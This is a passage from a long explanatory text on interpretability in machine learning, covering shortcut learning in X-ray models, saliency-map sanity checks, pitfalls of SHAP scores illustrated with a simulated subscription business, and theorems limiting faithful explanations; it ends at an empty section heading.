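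DeGrave and colleagues tested each detector on its own dataset and on the other detector's. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for the first detector and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the second. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the first lost about half of its performance above chance and the second about 60%. Using data from a single region had not prevented the problem, because the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were collected in different years.

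DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. It was no smaller for simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts. It also remained when they counted only the Spanish patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged suspicious. They ran this check because the two datasets might have defined a positive case differently, since a patient can test positive and have normal-looking lungs.

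Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, chose a prediction task with no medical basis. Their 2024 study used over 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 patients from five sites. They trained a small convolutional network to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. These scores are modest, but knee X-rays should not allow either prediction to do better than chance.

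The network probably used clues to where, when and with what equipment the X-ray was taken, and perhaps to the patient's sex or background. If diets differ between the five sites, recognising the site helps to predict diet. The predictions would then be as accurate as reported, but it would be wrong to conclude that beer leaves a trace in the knee. The researchers had little success in removing the clues. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, when they blocked one clue, the network started using another that it had not used before. It could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray.

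### What a drop at a new site indicates

A loss of accuracy at a new hospital can be a sign of a shortcut, but it can also have other causes. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker than Indiana's, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines used for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labels were also broader, counting as pneumonia any case in which a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the effects of these differences.

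Stable accuracy at a new hospital is even harder to interpret than a drop. A collapsed lung, for instance, is often treated with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model that detects drains could do well at every hospital that uses them but miss untreated patients, who are the ones that need a diagnosis. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, earlier care has shaped the data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets, so a detector could use either one and keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. They conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of COVID-19. This seems likely, although they inferred it from several experiments and did not measure it directly.

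A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

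### Equal scores, different models

In the invented example, the marker rule is more accurate on the training data, so almost any successful training run will produce a model that uses it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe another way to end up with a bad model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores, as in a Rashomon set. Those scores can't be used to pick out the good model.

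Suppose that in the training data the shadow s and the marker m always occur together, so that both equal 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. The model computes

score = a × s + b × m

and calls a patient sick if the score is above 0.5. Every choice with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. At a hospital without markers, m is always 0 and a sick patient's score is just a. If a = 0.9, the model detects every sick patient, and if a = 0.1, it detects none. The training data contain no sick patient without a marker, so they cannot identify a. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random starting weights, settle its value.

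D'Amour and colleagues found this effect in every area they examined, which included image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in choices such as the random starting point and had equivalent held-out scores. They then gave the models stress tests, which check a particular requirement, such as equal accuracy across groups of patients or stable output when someone edits an irrelevant detail of the image. The results varied between models, whereas a mismatch between training data and real use should, by itself, have made them all fail in much the same way.

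The published COVID-19 detectors often came as instructions for training a model rather than as finished models. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that randomness in training meant the same instructions could produce a range of models. He and his colleagues therefore trained and audited hundreds of models for their study.

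The two problems call for different remedies. If a model scores higher by using the shortcut than by recognising the disease, the data has to change. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help list likely confounders in advance. If good and bad models score equally well, developers can use stress tests to choose between them, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this can be done without reducing held-out accuracy.

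### Heat maps and their sanity checks

A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a post-hoc explanation that colours each pixel by an attribution score. The simplest kind shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. DeGrave and colleagues used a more elaborate method called expected gradients. It gradually turns a reference X-ray x′ into the patient's X-ray x and records how sensitive the output f is to each pixel on the way:

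score of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The average covers many reference images and many points between each reference and the patient's image. A pixel gets a high score if it differs from the references and the output is sensitive to it.

For the COVID-19 detectors, these maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows left over from journal figures, and the edges of the image. To test whether the side markers affected the predictions, the researchers took an X-ray to which a detector had given a COVID-19 probability of about one in a million and pasted in the marker from a positive X-ray. The probability rose to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another pair of images, where the maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping them made no significant difference,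 so in both cases the maps correctly indicated whether the marker mattered.

Other methods produce maps that have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever it has learned. The other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels, so there is nothing useful to learn. A heat map that looks the same afterwards cannot be explaining what the original network learned. Some established methods failed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a model or training data. An outline of the lungs would look like a sensible explanation to a radiologist, whatever the network was doing.

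*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods in that study fully passed. It describes maps for a handwritten zero that looked reasonable even though they came from a network that had been trained on random labels and did no better than chance. Later researchers have disputed how much a failure proves. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), one group argued that the results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation had failed the original tests, but it passed when that group combined several objects in one picture, so that a map had to pick out the relevant one. A failure may therefore be due to easy images or to a bad method. A pass is also weak evidence, since a map can change along with the model and still be wrong about what the model uses.

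Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of an image a model used, not which property of that part. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks could still diagnose them. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but no such sign for glaucoma, an eye disease. The heat maps couldn't rule out shortcuts for glaucoma either, because a network can use the correct part of the eye but the wrong property of it. The knee predictions also came with heat maps, even though nothing in a knee shows whether someone eats beans, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls these maps spurious.

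A shortcut can also be spread too widely for a heat map to isolate. Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that identified hospitals, and the clearest ones highlighted a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. The researchers had to filter out weaker contributions to get maps this clear. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the marker would therefore have left most of the shortcut in place.

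### Shortcuts in recent models

General-purpose models have the same problem. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers prompted a model that handles both images and text to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the main concepts it used was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors, which shows that a doctor already suspected illness. The model had no special training for the task, so collecting a better set of X-rays for one diagnosis would not necessarily have removed the shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, also from 2026, warns that when hospitals build many tools on one pre-trained model, its shortcuts can pass into all of them.

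Some clues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews evidence that networks can use traces of age, sex or race in chest X-rays, mammograms and brain scans. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to edit real chest X-rays and found signs that leading diagnostic models may use one disease as a clue to another, which could happen if the two often occur together in the training data. Such studies show that newer and larger models still take shortcuts, but they don't measure how often this happens in the systems hospitals use.

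### When a model must have learned causes

Trained models can learn more than the correlations in these cases. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The result holds however the agent was trained and whatever is inside it. It also covers classifiers, because an agent here is anything that chooses an output to achieve a goal.

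The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. In a simplified case, an agent guesses whether a patient has an infection and scores a point if it is right. We want to know q, the probability of infection if we expose someone to the germ. We tell the agent that, with probability p, we have exposed the patient, and that otherwise we have made sure the patient is not infected. The probability of infection is then p × q, so the best guess is "infected" when p × q is above 0.5. We raise p from zero and note where the guess changes. If it changes at p = 0.625, then q = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. This is an interventional probability, P(infected | do(exposed)), and the agent could not have switched at the right point without somehow encoding it. Richens and Everitt show that enough experiments of this kind reveal the whole causal network of variables that affect the agent's score.

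A real agent will make mistakes, and its regret, δ, is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. For small δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

The theorem's conditions are demanding:

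- The agent must do well under every change in a very large set, which includes fixing, shifting or scrambling any variable in the environment, and random mixtures of these changes.
- It has to do so without retraining, although it may be told what has changed.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise there is nothing to adapt to.
- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score.

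The result also fails in rare, finely balanced environments. Under the last condition, it applies to diagnosis from an X-ray but not to deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home, because that decision affects survival. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to relax this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper whose title indicates such an extension.

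A high score on one dataset meets none of the demands about change. It shows only that the model does well under the conditions that produced that dataset, and those conditions are usually compatible with several causal stories. If x is something in the image and y is the disease, then

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The first factorisation fits a world in which the disease causes x, and the second a world in which x causes the disease. Removing x would have different effects in these two worlds, but both factorisations give exactly the same data, so the direction of cause cannot be identified without further assumptions.

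Good results at two or three outside hospitals are better evidence, but they cover only a few of the changes the theorem requires. The COVID-19 detectors failed a very small one, the replacement of a printed letter. This changes a single variable that has no effect on the disease, so a model with the right causal structure would have given the same answer before and after. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these detectors, but it does suggest a better way to look for causal knowledge in a model, which is to change many things about its inputs deliberately and check whether its answers change when they should.

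## A subscription-renewal model and the scores that rank its inputs

When a model has named inputs, such as age or income, researchers usually rank the inputs by their attribution scores instead of drawing a heat map. The best-known method for computing these scores is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

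The documentation of the SHAP software library includes a warning about these scores, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, simulate the customers of a subscription business. Because they wrote the simulation, they know what makes a customer renew and can check the scores against it.

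### Ten thousand customers with known causes

The company records eight variables for each of 10,000 customers: the discount offered, advertising spend, monthly usage, time since the last product upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, all interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. It does not record how much each customer needs the product or how many bugs they run into. Dillon and colleagues fit an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict who will renew.

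Discount, advertising spend and bugs reported get the largest scores overall. Surprisingly, customers who report more bugs have higher predicted chances of renewing, and customers with larger discounts have lower ones.

The simulation's code shows where these patterns come from. Leaving out several terms, it sets

log-odds of renewal = 7 × (0.18 × need + 0.05 × discount − 0.0025 × bugs faced + 0 × ad spend + …)

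A larger discount therefore makes a customer slightly more likely to renew. But the simulated sales staff give the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. Customers with a need of −1 get an average discount of about 31%, and those with a need of +1 get about 19%. The extra 12 points of discount add only 0.04 to the log-odds of renewal, while the lower need subtracts 2.52. Need is a confounder that the company never recorded, so the model uses the discount as a sign of low need.

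Need also explains the bug reports. People who value the product use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they report a larger share of the bugs they find. Reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one lowers a 50% chance of renewing to about 49.6%. A manager who took the scores as advice would wrongly conclude that more bugs would increase renewals.

Advertising has no effect in this simulation, yet its scores rise with spending. In this case the company did record the confounders, which are usage and product upgrades. It spends more on heavy users and on customers whose product was recently upgraded, and both groups renew more often. XGBoost favours simple models, so it uses advertising spend, which summarises usage and upgrades in one variable. This mistake is harder to catch than the one about bugs because people already expect advertising to work.

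| Input variable | Pattern in the scores | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Need, not recorded |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Need, not recorded |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | Usage and upgrades, both recorded |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Interactions get part of the credit |
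| Economy | Positive | Positive | No difference |

The economy is the safe variable because the simulation draws it at random for each customer, so it is unrelated to need and to all the other inputs. Real data rarely contain such a variable unless they come from an experiment. Sales calls are a milder problem because they affect renewal partly by leading to further interactions, which the model includes as a separate input. When Dillon and colleagues fit a model on sales calls alone, the scores come much closer to the true effect.

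The finance department can still use the model to forecast revenue while the company treats customers as before. Problems arise when another team uses the scores to decide what to change.

### Estimating one effect at a time

To find out whether advertising works, Dillon and colleagues turn to double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one chosen variable. It has three steps:

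1. Fit a model that predicts advertising spend from the possible confounders.
2. Fit another model that predicts renewal from the same confounders.
3. Check whether the errors of one model go along with the errors of the other.

The last step estimates the slope θ in

renewal − predicted renewal ≈ θ × (ad spend − predicted ad spend)

Suppose two customers have the same usage and upgrade date, but the company happened to spend more on one of them. If advertising works, that customer should be somewhat more likely to renew than the confounders predict. The simulation creates such differences by multiplying usage by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99 when it sets the spending. The method correctly finds no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

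For the discount, the same method incorrectly gives a large negative effect. The other seven variables cannot fully predict how much a customer needs the product, so the unexplained parts of both the discount and renewal still reflect need. Without further assumptions, the effect is not identifiable from these records, however many customers they cover.

The company could solve this by offering discounts at random. If that is impossible, it may be able to use partial randomness, such as emailing randomly chosen customers to encourage them to try a new function and comparing their renewals with those of customers who didn't get the email. A sharp cut-off, such as a benefit that starts at $5,000 of monthly revenue, can also help because customers just above and below it should be similar.

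Even when all the confounders are recorded, someone has to decide which variables to adjust for. Sales calls have part of their effect through interactions, and adjusting for interactions would hide that part. Failing to adjust for usage would make advertising appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Dillon and colleagues consider adjusting the safer choice when in doubt. But the ranking of scores cannot determine which variables to adjust for, because it doesn't show which variables influence which.

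### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows its formula from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to share a team's winnings fairly. Imagine that the players join one at a time. Each player gets credit for the amount by which the winnings rise on joining, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP, the players are the input variables. The winnings v(S) are the model's average output when the variables in a set S have their actual values and values from the data fill in the rest. With n variables, the score of variable j is

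φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. The scores of all the variables add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that only Shapley values, among methods that add up contributions in this way, have three desirable properties. One is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a variable contributes more regardless of the other inputs, the variable's score must not fall. Exact computation is usually slow, because eight variables already form 256 sets and each further variable doubles the number. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact method for models built from decision trees. For other models, SHAP usually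 relies on sampling.

For a linear model with independently filled-in values, the formula reduces to

φⱼ = slope × (value − average value)

The straight-line model of school grades had a slope of 0.77. A pupil whose Portuguese grade is three points above average gets a score of 0.77 × 3 = 2.31, a pupil three points below average gets −2.31, and a pupil with the average grade gets zero. The slope is positive for all three, so the sign of a single score depends on whether the pupil is above or below average as well as on how the model uses the grade.

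The main alternative, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), creates artificial inputs near the case in question, records the model's outputs for them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the inputs nearest the case. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

The Shapley formula can divide quantities other than a prediction. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses it in an explicitly causal analysis to work out how much each recorded variable contributes to the confounding in a comparison. The analyst, not the formula, supplies the causal assumptions in such a study.

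### Two answers for a duplicated input

The definition of v(S) leaves open how to fill in the missing inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much depends on this with an example that is small enough to work out by hand. In a slightly rescaled version of it, a model has two inputs and simply returns one of them:

f(x) = x₁

In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both are 1 in half of the records and −1 in the other half, so each averages 0. We want to explain the output when both are 1. That output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two scores must add up to 1.

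We can fill in missing inputs independently, by drawing them from all the records, or conditionally, by drawing them only from records that match the known inputs. If we know only that x₂ = 1, independent filling makes x₁ equal to 1 or −1 equally often, and the average output is 0. Conditional filling uses only records with x₂ = 1, in which x₁ is also 1, so the average output is 1.

| Known inputs | v(S), filled in independently | v(S), filled in conditionally |
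|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders of arrival, each with a weight of ½. Independent filling gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

Conditional filling gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½ and φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

The scores of 1 and 0 describe what happens when someone changes the numbers that go into the program. Changing x₂ alone never alters the output. Janzing and colleagues write this as an intervention on the inputs:

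E[output | do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, other inputs drawn independently of x_S)]

The scores of ½ and ½ describe how much each input would help someone guess the output. Either input alone reveals the output completely, so they share the credit equally. The scores measure association, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the program never uses it.

Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is the right choice for explaining a model. The original SHAP paper proposed conditional filling and used independent filling only as an approximation, so they consider the approximation better than the theory. However, independent filling runs the model on combinations such as x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, which never occur in the data and on which nobody has tested the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree in general only if the inputs are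 independent of each other. In a ten-item checklist for reporting scores, they ask researchers to state which method they used.

Neither pair of scores measures the inputs' effects in the world. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers on the same office wall, and the model predicts how many people will switch on a fan. Warming either thermometer with a hand would not make anyone switch on a fan, so both effects are zero, but the scores are 1 and 0, or ½ and ½. A model that returned x₂ instead would make the same predictions on these data but reverse the scores of 1 and 0. Janzing and colleagues stress that their causal language applies only to the program. Outside it, the predicted quantity may even be a cause of the inputs.

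Independent filling can also hide an association. The score of x₂ is 0 although it is perfectly correlated with the output. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, found similar failures in simulations with random forests and neural networks, where variables strongly correlated with the outcome appeared unimportant. For a first look at the data, Vowels recommends directly measuring each variable's association with the outcome.

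It is also risky to drop a variable because its score is low. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, show that doing so may harm predictions, and that removing a high-scoring variable may not. In the example above, we could delete x₁ and refit the model on x₂ without making its predictions worse.

### What a score reveals about the model's behaviour

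The scores are not effects in the world, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models, SHAP scores also cannot reliably show how the model would respond to a change in an input. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, could not rely on them to learn whether reporting a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval.

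Their theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for a set of comparison cases (the baseline). It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does integrated gradients, which is related to the method used for the COVID-19 heat maps.

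A model with a single input shows the problem. Let x be income in some convenient unit. The applicant has x = 1, and the baseline is one person with x = 0. By completeness, the score of income must be f(1) − f(0). Now compare two models:

- Model A: f(x) = x
- Model B: f(x) = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and f(x) = 2 − x above that

Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so income scores 1 in both. But a small increase in income raises model A's output and lowers model B's. The score depends on a comparison with someone whose income is very different, while the applicant is asking about small changes to their own. Linearity lets us hide the same pair of functions in models with many inputs.

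The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to an input near a given case, and any test that uses only the scores to decide between them. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Sensitivity here is the chance that the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the test correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Both are worst-case values over all the models considered. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

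The conditions are fairly mild. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the family of possible models must, roughly, include models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

A worst-case result might not hold for networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close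 to chance.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the model's behaviour. It also leaves room for the gradient, which correctly describes the response to a sufficiently small change. And anyone who can run the model can simply change the input and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many trials this takes if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. With n random trials, the chance of detecting that an input matters is at least

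1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is the range over which we vary the input, ε is the smallest change in output we care about, and L is the limit on the rate of change. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five trials have a 92% chance of detecting a single influential input. Ten inputs that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, need roughly 20,000 trials. A computer can run that many, and the answer comes with a guarantee.

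In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone left possible. By this definition, SHAP scores are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they are if we know that the tree is shallow. This fits Rudin's position and is awkward for defenders of SHAP, because the explanations are most dependable for models that people could have read anyway.

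SHAP has a similar weakness when researchers use it to rank patterns inside a network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), its rankings poorly matched the measured effects of intervening on those patterns.

### A decisive input with a score of zero

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an example in which exact SHAP scores rank irrelevant inputs above the only one that matters. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. Its model uses three inputs: whether the student is an honours student, whether the family home is urban, and whether the field of study is humanities, arts or sciences.

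The model predicts one activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts seven for urban arts students, four for non-urban arts students, and zero for everyone else. Consider an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences. The prediction is one activity, and it stays at one whatever we enter for home and field. Only a change in honours status can alter it. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, the scores are:

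| Input | Value | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Honours | Yes | 0 |
| Home | Urban | 0.08 |
| Field | Sciences | −0.50 |

Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel out when averaged over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. If it is added first, it lowers the prediction from the average of 1.42 to 1, but if it is added after the field of study, it raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1.

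If we lower the model's predictions for arts students without honours from seven activities to three and from four to two, its predictions for our student and every other honours student stay the same. But the ranking changes because of these people, who have little in common with our student. Honours status now gets a score of 0.28, the largest of the three, and field of study gets −0.22.

The article instead recommends explaining a prediction by finding a smallest set of inputs that guarantees it. Here that set contains only honours status. Such explanations follow strictly from the model, but they can be slow to compute for complex models.

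A defender of SHAP could reply that the two methods answer different questions. This student's prediction is below 1.42 largely because arts students without honours pull the average up, so it makes sense that studying sciences gets a negative score. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) points out, however, that supporters have long presented the scores as measures of an input's influence on the prediction. The scores correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the average, but they mislead a student who asks what determined the prediction or what would change it.

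How often this happens in practice is less clear. A check of all yes-or-no functions with four yes-or-no inputs found no complete reversal, in which every relevant input scores zero and every irrelevant input has a nonzero score. Milder mismatches were common, and one type occurred in more than 99% of the functions. These functions are much smaller than real models, so the percentages may not apply to real models.

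### Scores as effects in published research

Researchers do use the scores to draw conclusions about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* examines 150 business papers that applied SHAP or LIME, 91% of which used SHAP. In 42% of the papers, the researchers used the scores to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model, and about three-quarters of these papers appeared in leading journals. Another 15% of the 150 papers were ambiguous.

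The survey counted any claim about how a variable relates to the outcome, including purely descriptive ones, so not all of these conclusions were causal. But some papers advised policymakers to act on the highest-scoring variables, or wrote that increasing these variables would increase the outcome. The renewal example shows what such advice could lead to.

The same study tests the practice on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, using a simple linear rule for approval. A neural network predicted the decisions with an accuracy of 86%. For one applicant with no late payments, the number of late payments got the largest positive score. Late payments hurt an applicant's chances, and the score was positive because this applicant had fewer than average. A careless reader might conclude instead that late payments help people get loans.

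This applicant's negative score for being married was harder to justify, because being married slightly raised the chance of approval under the true rule. The network had probably learned this weak effect wrongly. Dividing each score by the variable's distance from its average made the results more accurate but still not reliable. The study concludes that researchers may use the scores to suggest hypotheses but should test these by other means.

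Among 1,151 scientific articles that matched a search for explainable AI and related terms, *Rule of Thumb* (2026) identified 56 that used such methods in this exploratory way, to form new scientific hypotheses. Of those, 39 used SHAP. This use is legitimate if someone then tests the hypotheses, but the count does not show whether anyone did.

Medical papers vary in how carefully they describe the scores. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that a high score for embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* says that a negative score "indicates a protective or lowering effect". This is defensible as a statement about predicted risk, but asthma would probably have had a negative score in the pneumonia records, and the same wording would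 have described it as protective.

### Finding errors in data and models

SHAP scores are more useful when people treat them as clues to follow up. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a model meant to predict who would develop high blood pressure. Drugs for high blood pressure received some of the highest scores. The researchers realised from this that their data included patients who probably already had the condition but lacked a diagnosis code. Spelling variants and coding errors had let these patients through the filter meant to exclude them.

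After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed the patients who already had the disease and retrained the model. Its AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922 because it had lost some easy cases. But the new model suited its purpose better, since predicting an existing disease is of little use. One of the top inputs to a model that predicts heart attacks was an assessment of the risk of falling. The researchers suspect that it stood in for old age and frailty, and they say that the scores cannot reveal causes.

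Scores can also help a hospital monitor a model in use. Lundberg and colleagues studied a model that predicts how long medical procedures will take, based on 147,000 procedures and 2,185 input variables. They applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction and plotted the results over time to see which variables were making the predictions better or worse. To test this, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data, and the change was visible in the plot for one of the rooms. They also used the plots to find corrupted data that nobody had noticed.

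These uses are consistent with the impossibility theorem because the researchers didn't rely on the score alone. They used it to decide where to look, then checked the patient records or the data system. A false lead would have wasted some of their time, whereas a company that cuts its discounts because of a negative score could lose customers.

Lundberg and colleagues also argue that a complex model explained with SHAP can be easier to interpret than a simple model. They simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index, with a curved relationship between body mass index and risk. A linear model could not fit the curve and gave weight to irrelevant variables instead, even where it was as accurate as a tree-based model. Its coefficients were easy to read but misleading. An additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used could have fit the curve and remained readable,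 so the example is a stronger argument against linear models than against interpretable models in general.

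## A proof that a complete explanation of a capable model cannot always be short

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits attribution scores such as SHAP, but it leaves open whether some other method could explain a model completely. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies to every method. They show that four conditions cannot all hold together:

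- The environment is complex, meaning that the correct outputs are hard to describe even for someone who has the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed procedure can recover from it the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations of chatbots and image generators must give up complete faithfulness, because users won't accept poor performance or unreadable explanations, and nobody can make language simpler.

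### Perplexity and Kolmogorov complexity

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the correct output. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm to base 2 is 3 bits. The logarithms for successive tokens (words or parts of words) add up, so a text of 10,000 tokens, each with a probability of 1/8, has a log perplexity of 30,000 bits. Lower is better, and a model that gave the whole text a probability of 1 would score zero.

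The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given output, to measure the complexity of the environment. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates the idea with two numbers of similar size. "One billion" is quick to write in words, while 1,735,268,394 takes much longer because it has no pattern that would shorten it. Similarly, a very short program can print "01" a million times, but a program that prints a typical random string has to contain the string. The conditional complexity, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the languages.

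No general procedure can compute this quantity. Compressing a file gives an upper limit, but it can't rule out a shorter program that nobody has found.

Suzuki and Wang measure the environment's complexity by the average complexity of the correct outputs. They don't use the complexity of the whole probability distribution because one very unlikely output can make it high. If a tiny amount of probability in a simple distribution moves to an output that needs a very long description, the new distribution is complex, because a program for it would reveal that output. Yet a model that ignores the change predicts almost as well and has a short explanation.

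### The inequality and its proof

The theorem states that

average log perplexity + average length of the explanation ≥ average C(y | x) − small terms

All quantities are in bits, and the averages are over the inputs and correct outputs that the environment produces. Each explanation only has to cover the model's response to a single input. An explanation of its responses to all inputs must be at least about as long as the longest of these single-response explanations.

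The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints the correct output:

1. A fixed reading program uses the explanation to calculate the model's probability for any output.
2. These probabilities determine a code in which likely outputs get short code words. If four outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their code words can be 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so the string 0111100 can only mean 0, 111, 10, 0. An output's code word is about as long as its log perplexity.
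3. Anyone who has the explanation and the code word for the correct output can decode it and recover that output.
4. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder therefore form a program that prints the correct output. This program cannot be shorter than the shortest one, whose length is C(y | x).

Suppose the correct outputs have an average complexity of 40,000 bits and the model's average log perplexity is 30,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then average at least about 10,000 bits. If a better model has an average log perplexity of 25,000 bits, the minimum rises to about 15,000 bits.

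One small term is twice the logarithm of the explanation's length, only about 27 bits here. The other is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the output. Suzuki and Wang give no figure for it, but their proof subtracts at least three times the length of the reading program. A reading program of just 5,000 bits would cancel the whole 10,000, and one that understood ordinary English would be far longer. The theorem therefore shows what happens when environments become complex enough, but it can't be used to work out how many pages a particular model's explanation needs.

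### How much the theorem requires in practice

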